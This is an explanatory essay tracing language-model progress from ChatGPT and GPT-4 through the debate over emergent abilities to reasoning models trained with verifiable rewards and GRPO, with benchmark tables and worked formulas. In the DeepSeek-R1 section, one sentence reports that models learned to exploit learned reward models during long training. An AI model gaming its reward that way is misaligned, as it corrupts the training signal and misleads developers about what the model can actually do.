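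Human preference is a fairer test of a chatbot than exam questions. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers in the same week as ChatGPT, so the two are convenient to compare. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to text-davinci-003's only 52.9% of the time, while they preferred text-davinci-003 to an older fine-tuned version of GPT-3 by about two to one. But the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Without that limit, it won 89% of the time in a slightly different test with an automated judge. Both the human and automated judges liked longer answers, so it's hard to know how much of the larger figure reflects better answers. The comparison also covers only single questions, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT for conversation. Fedus thought the conversational data had made a big difference.

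### A million users in five days

Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. GPT-3 had taken about two years to reach that number, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022).

The best-known figure for the following weeks is much less certain. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, an outside firm that estimates web traffic. Willison thought another press report was more reliable. It cited two people with knowledge of the figures, who gave more than 30 million users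 and roughly five million visits a day, while the UBS note gave 13 million daily visitors. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) gave just over five million users.

OpenAI's later figures count weekly users. 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a retrospective by a Chinese technology outlet, lists 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. Even on the lowest early estimate, ChatGPT was adopted far more widely than any earlier language model. Its abilities had not made a similar jump, so user numbers are a poor guide to how much the models had improved.

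Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) wrote in December that ChatGPT far exceeded many researchers' expectations too, and that those expectations came from the original GPT-3. Anyone who had last looked closely in 2020 saw more than two years of progress at once. Under AI Impacts' formula, those years must be subtracted from the size of the jump.

### Ease of use as a gain in ability

Leike said that the team didn't know what drove the enthusiasm, and that he would love to know. Several things had changed at once. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web page, kept up a conversation, and was better at working out what people meant because of its training. A common explanation is that the first leap was in the interface. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compares ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator and the iPod, since web browsers and MP3 players had existed for years before most people took them up.

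The comparison fits the public's experience, but it understates the role of the training. A chat window in front of the original GPT-3 would still have produced writing exercises about frogs. For someone who will never spend an hour looking for the right prompt, a model that needs one can't do the task. On this view, ease of use is part of what a system can do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach, measuring improvements made after pretraining by how much extra training computation would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveys were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold. The InstructGPT result is more extreme, because raters preferred the outputs of a model with the new training to those of a model a hundred times larger without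 it.

Standard benchmarks were poorly suited to measuring this gain. Researchers usually gave the models a few solved examples before each question, as they did for the MMLU scores above, and those examples provided much of the benefit that an ordinary user gets from chat training. An expert with a good prompt and a first-time user could therefore disagree about how much had changed in 2022 and both be right, because chat training helped the first-time user more.

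The evidence suggests that ChatGPT's launch was a product change that made an existing line of models useful enough for the general public. Models' ability to follow instructions jumped in 2022, but most of that gain came with InstructGPT in January, and measures of knowledge and reasoning show little sign of a jump in November. A single release can't establish a change in the rate of progress, and the only such change that Epoch AI found in its frontier scores probably came later.

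## GPT-4 and the dispute over sudden abilities, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. It accepted images as well as text, but it was still a chat model. OpenAI pretrained it to predict text and then trained it on human feedback, as it had done with GPT-3.5. The company did not disclose the model's size, data, hardware or training compute, so outsiders couldn't tell which of these explained the improvement over GPT-3.5.

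OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after the human feedback stage of training on multiple-choice exam questions, and the two versions did equally well on average. GPT-4's exam results therefore came mostly from pretraining. Human feedback mattered more on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that have popular but false answers. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, and the large improvement came after human feedback.

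On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% for GPT-3.5 to 86.4% for GPT-4. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. The biggest gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%. That gain is less trustworthy because OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data and lists step-by-step prompting only for GPT-4.

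Raters noticed a smaller difference, preferring GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. On the log-odds scale used above for InstructGPT, that is a lead of 0.86, about half of InstructGPT's 1.73 lead over GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the prompts and raters were different. Still, it makes sense that chat training did more for preferences and GPT-4 did more for exam scores, since GPT-3.5 could already answer many everyday requests acceptably.

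### Exam scores and the bar exam

OpenAI also gave both models exams designed for people. The gains were very uneven.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 | 700 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
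| LeetCode programming problems, hard (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

The bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, got the most attention. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documented source for the GPT-4 figure. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure roughly matches a chart from Illinois's February sitting, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July.

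GPT-4's percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July, so GPT-4's 298 ranks much higher among the February candidates. Martínez puts it at about the 68th percentile of the July candidates. He estimates the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed. Its essays did worse, at roughly the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

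The dispute over the percentile barely affects the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 85 points more, which Martínez himself calls an impressive leap. But percentiles exaggerate some gains and hide others. Most candidates score near the middle, so a model that improves there overtakes many people, while the same gain in points at either end would hardly change its rank.

### What OpenAI predicted in advance

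OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. The first forecast was for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The company fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. Here $C$ is the amount of computation, $b$ is negative, so that the loss falls as $C$ grows, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss on a collection of its own code was very close to it.

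The second forecast was for HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation:

$$-E_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The average runs over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. If $k$ were 0.1 (an invented value), a thousandfold increase in computation would halve the left side. A typical pass rate of 6.25% would then rise to 25%, and another thousandfold increase would raise it to 50%.

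OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, the method only works for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, which excludes the problems on which a new ability might appear.

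GPT-4 also reversed an earlier trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

So GPT-4 could be on trend in one sense and a leap in another. Its loss matched what OpenAI expected for a model trained with that much computation. But when a company spends far more on a training run than before, a single release can move far along the trend, and the public sees a jump. OpenAI's forecasts covered text prediction and short programs, and its report contains no such forecast for the bar exam.

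### Thirteen points, then a flat year

In September 2026, Epoch AI published scores for these models on its combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4, updated version | June 2023 | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
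| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | not given |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |

The first GPT-4 scored 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is more than two years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning training. The uncertainty intervals of the two scores don't overlap, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 118.2, which would reduce the gap to 8 points. The June version of GPT-4 scored 4 points below the March version, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

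The three-stage scheme of chat, reasoning and agents does not mark this gap, even though it is larger than the gap of about ten points between GPT-4 and o1-preview, the model that begins the reasoning stage. If stages are supposed to mark the largest improvements, there is more reason to begin one with GPT-4 than with o1-preview.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4 was a level jump. AI Impacts' formula requires a rate of progress from before the event, but Epoch AI's data for this analysis begin in January 2023, which leaves hardly any earlier frontier to measure. The rate of 6 points a year comes from GPT-4 and its successors, so applying it to the period before GPT-4 assumes that progress was equally slow then.

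GPT-4 led for a year, during which the frontier hardly moved. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

The flat year in the best score seems to be partly the result of GPT-4's unusually early release, though someone who watched only that score could easily have concluded that progress had stalled. GPT-4 started three points above the straight line that Epoch AI later fitted to the non-reasoning frontier, at a level the line reached only in September 2023. By the end of February 2024 the line had risen to 129, and Claude 3 Opus was about two and a half points below it. This comparison is weakened by the fact that Epoch AI fitted the line to both models' scores, so it was bound to pass near them.

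Other developers were catching up. Meta's Llama 2-70B, which anyone could download, matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 the same month. The top score began rising again in 2024, with three records between April and June. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, which was released less than four months earlier. All three record-setters were chat models, so the flat period ended before anyone could buy a reasoning model. By October 2026, Mollick counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 had been at its release, including nineteen that could run on a phone.

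### Abilities missing from small models

While the abilities of the best models stayed level, researchers argued about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. The argument began before GPT-4. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart against model size, scores stay near random guessing up to some point and then rise well above it, so extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

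"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" listed dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Even the full GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about five times the training computation of the largest models that had failed.

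The benefits of a training method could also emerge only at scale. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got much smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, and OpenAI's raters liked an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training can lower it.

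### How steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. The main idea needs only basic probability. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one step's success doesn't depend on the others. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is $p \times p$, and each further step multiplies it by $p$ again, so

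$$P(\text{whole task succeeds}) = p^n$$

In a ten-step task, raising the chance of success at each step, $p$, from 50% to 60% increases the chance of finishing from 0.1% to 0.6%. Raising $p$ from 90% to 100% increases it from 35% to 100%. Almost all the visible gain comes as $p$ approaches 100%. For a task of $n$ steps, the slope of the curve, $np^{n-1}$, gives the exact rate. With ten steps, adding one percentage point to $p$ raises the chance of finishing by about 0.02 points at $p = 50\%$ and about 6 points at $p = 95\%$.

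A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, so a step can be one token. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(N/c)^\alpha$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The chance of a correct token is then $p = e^{-(N/c)^\alpha}$, and the chance that all $n$ tokens of an answer are correct is $p^n$. The table below uses invented numbers, with the loss halving each time the model becomes ten times larger.

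| Parameters | One token right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Average errors in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 16.0 |
| 100 million | 45% | 2% | under 0.001% | 11.0 |
| 1 billion | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 10 billion | 82% | 37% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 78% | 37% | 1.0 |

On a test of 200 questions with 20-token answers, the three smallest models would almost always score zero, and the ability would seem to appear somewhere between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The number of errors, however, falls steadily as the models get larger. Taking the logarithm of the score also removes the sharp rise, because $\log(p^n) = n\log p$, which helps explain why OpenAI could forecast the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate.

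Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They then looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. They also made smoothly improving image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

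The formula depends on errors being independent, which the three researchers acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on 20-step problems. If its errors are scattered at random, it solves 12% of the problems. If it gets nine problems in ten entirely right and fails every step of the tenth, it solves 90%. Real models fall in between, so $p^n$ can make progress look more sudden than it is.

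*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. The pass-or-fail measure may be the right one for a user deciding whether to rely on a model, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and for that user the ability does arrive quickly. The finer measure is better for a researcher trying to predict the ability. This is the earlier distinction between a usefulness threshold and a jump in ability.

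### Thresholds that better scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers even while still too small to score above chance. But Wei and colleagues could not predict from this at what size the score would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only to have shown that some reported cases of emergence were probably illusions, not to have ruled it out. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists agreed it had not been ruled out.

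The best evidence that some thresholds are real comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their benchmark scores with their pretraining loss instead of their size. Size alone is a poor guide, since a smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one. Models with the same loss scored about equally well on the 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

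On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues then repeated the two exam tests with continuous measures. One was simply the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and it showed the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make sudden rises disappear. It did improve before the threshold, but this can happen without any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in one random option gets an average Brier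 score of 1.5. If it learns only to spread its confidence equally, the score improves to

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

although it is still guessing. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence against the view that every sudden ability is an artifact of scoring, but weaker evidence for leaps, because scores began to improve once the loss fell below 2.2 and then climbed gradually. The value 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the developers divide it into tokens, so it cannot be applied to other models. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will reach further thresholds.

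A threshold can also come from the structure of a network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, the stages of calculation that text passes through. Changing the scoring would not help a model with too few layers. This one artificial task proves that such limits exist, but not how many everyday abilities have them.

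### Can researchers see a sudden change coming?

Since 2025, more of the research has been about prediction, but many tasks remain hard to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that better scoring reduces the irregularity without removing it. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple curve across a series of models trained under controlled conditions, but noise and emergent abilities frequently break the pattern among models that developers trained in different ways.

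Chance may explain some of the difficulty in predicting when abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in which models that started training from different random numbers abruptly acquired abilities such as copying a string, but at different points in training. Each ability appeared together with a particular attention pattern, a tendency to draw on certain earlier words when predicting the next one. When the researchers inserted the learned pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often.

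These results could explain how averages can rise smoothly even when individual models change suddenly. If ten models each jump from 0% to 100% at a different time, their average rises in steps of only ten points. A developer who can afford only one very large training run sees just one of those jumps.

In small models, researchers can sometimes predict when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 language models with identical settings and watched for an internal component that usually forms before a model learns to continue repeated patterns. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as they formed the component, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the run. But in an artificial language designed to mislead the method, the component alone gave a false alarm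 in all ten runs where the model was unable to gain the ability. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms in those runs. The method requires researchers to know in advance which sign precedes an ability, and they know this for only a few simple abilities.

A more general method starts from the problem that small models score zero and so give no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees until the small models score something. They may show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. They then fit one curve to all the results. In its simplest form it is

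$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is now the base-10 logarithm of training computation, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used earlier. Setting $H$ to zero gives a prediction for the original test. With the invented values $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 8$ and $\beta_3 = -47$, a model trained with $10^{20}$ operations gets 0.1% without help and 27% with $H = 0.75$. A model with a thousand times more computation gets the same 27% with no help at all. Measuring how much the hints help the small model therefore says something about what extra computation would do.

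The researchers tried this on GSM8K with a series of models that scored near zero until about $10^{22}$ training operations. Using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, they predicted the accuracy of a model trained with $10^{23}$ to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

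This is strong evidence against the claim that abilities missing from small models are unpredictable in principle, at least for mathematics and exam questions. However, all the models already existed, so the method was tested on withheld results, whereas OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast before training. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help, and it can't predict an ability that nobody has written a test for.

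## Reasoning models, September 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI described the training only in outline, as large-scale reinforcement learning. It showed users a summary of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, instead of the original. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known full account of a comparable method.

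### From prompts to training

Reasoning models drew on earlier techniques. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when the prompt contained examples with worked steps, or merely the phrase "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, requires no further training. In the same year, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method of training a model on its own reasoning. The model wrote out reasoning for a set of questions, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

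The newer method also has a model learn from its own successful attempts, but it uses reinforcement learning and far more computation. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025, models at the start of that year used strategies such as working backwards only when prompted, but by the end of it most new models used them by default.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

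Karpathy credited the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with most of the gains of 2025. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A program compares each answer with the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

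In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on reasoning tasks without learned reward models like those used in chat training, because models learned to exploit them during long training. They also left out mathematical proofs because checking them automatically was too hard.

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the de facto algorithm for this kind of training. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally needs a second large network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce answers that do better than expected. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is

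$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that answer and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73$, and each wrong answer has $(0 - 0.25)/0.43 = -0.58$. The same calculation gives the other cases:

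| Correct answers out of 4 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. When every answer is wrong, the advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "optimization dead zone", since it covers exactly the problems on which the model most needs a new approach.

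The algorithm turns the advantages into changes to the model by increasing

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

averaged over many questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer $o_i$ to question $q$, divided by the probability before the update. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2 (an invented value), the algorithm would gain nothing from making a correct answer more than 20% likelier in one update, so a single lucky answer can't change the model too much. The term $\beta D_{KL}$ penalizes drift from a reference model, as in chat training. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move a long way from its starting point.

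DeepSeek first applied the method to a pretrained model that had received no chat training, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek rewarded answers only for being correct and for following a format that put the reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another.

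### How longer thinking raises accuracy

A trained model also does better when it writes more before it answers. Developers loosely call this extra writing "thinking", and the computation a model uses while answering is called inference compute. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if it must answer immediately, it has to work out the whole solution in the calculation for the first few tokens. A chain of thought spreads the work over thousands of tokens, and the model can use each intermediate result because it predicts every new token from all the text so far.

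A longer chain of reasoning also gives a model the chance to find and correct its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves only 35% of ten-step problems. If it corrects half of its errors, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves 60% of the problems.

Another way to use more inference compute is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works when the model reaches the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that majority voting over 64 attempts per question raised o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, from 74.4% to 83.3%. It raised the score of GPT-4o, a chat model that hadn't learned to use extra computation, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

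OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Its charts of both trends show computation on a logarithmic scale, so continued gains in accuracy require multiplying the amount of computation. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* compares Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, it scored 71 instead of 55 on a collection of benchmarks but used 160 million tokens instead of 7.4 million, almost 22 times as many.

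Training and thinking time are hard to separate because training teaches the model to think for longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not favor longer answers. The model began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Accuracy and length both jumped after 8,200 steps because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, without changing the training method.

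### The results of o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI compared o1 and o1-preview with GPT-4o, its leading chat model at the time. These are the scores for a single attempt at each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, contest mathematics | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
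| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table, but o1 scored far higher than either figure. The middle column better reflects what happened in September, because users could get only o1-preview. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for thinking time, so the table compares systems that used very different amounts of computation per answer.

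On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. A plausible reason is that physics questions more often require a long calculation, while biology questions depend more on knowing facts, which extra reasoning steps can't supply. On MMLU, o1 had little room to improve because GPT-4o already scored near the top.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is better evidence about the training method, because DeepSeek tested the same model throughout training. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025; the first version, from that January, gave 71.0%.

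R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1. The company first trained the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, trained on a broader set of examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential."

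### What the method was worth in pretraining compute

Scores rose by 27 points on one test and 65 on another, which gives no common measure of the size of this advance. In August 2025, Epoch AI therefore measured it by the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect, much as Davidson and colleagues had measured other improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI calculated this figure, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps.

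1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from compute.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the chat model from which the developer probably made it, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. Use the curve in reverse to find how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute used to train the chat model.

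If the curve has the simple form $S = \sigma(a\log_{10}C + b)$, where $S$ is the score and $C$ the compute, and the chat model lies on it, then

$$\text{gain} = 10^{\,(\text{logit}\,S_1 - \text{logit}\,S_0)/a}, \qquad \text{logit}\,S = \log\frac{S}{1-S}$$

where $S_0$ is the chat model's score and $S_1$ the reasoning model's. OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond, 50.6% and 77.3%, have logits of 0.02 and 1.23. With a slope $a$ of 1.26, chosen here for illustration, the gain is 9. With a slope of 0.9 it would be 22, and with 1.8 only about 5. The answer depends heavily on a slope that Epoch AI had to estimate from a handful of models.

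Epoch AI found a roughly ninefold gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their chat counterparts.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain is equivalent to about 20 months of growth in training compute. Epoch AI's range is equivalent to anywhere from no time at all to more than three years, so its estimate supports a sizeable jump on these tests but leaves the exact size uncertain.

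To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Measured by the height of the bars on Epoch AI's chart, the gain without extended thinking was about half of the total. If the two gains multiply, a tenfold improvement would be about 3.2 times from training and 3.2 times from longer thinking. However, with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the gain credited to training therefore came from longer thinking, so training alone probably accounts for less than half.

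Epoch AI lists other weaknesses. The data are sparse, some test questions may have leaked into training, and the paired models may differ in more than reasoning training. The curve also ignores other improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate too low. Gundlach and colleagues raise a more general problem with any single multiplier, which is that the gain can depend on the level of performance. They found that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They studied pretraining rather than reasoning, but their result is a good reason not to apply the figure of 10 to much larger models.

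### Did the training create ability or draw it out?

The chat training of 2022 mostly made existing ability easier to use. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about whether reasoning training did the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base model, the one from which reinforcement learning starts, many chances at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

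$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues reasoned that if training creates ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, is large.

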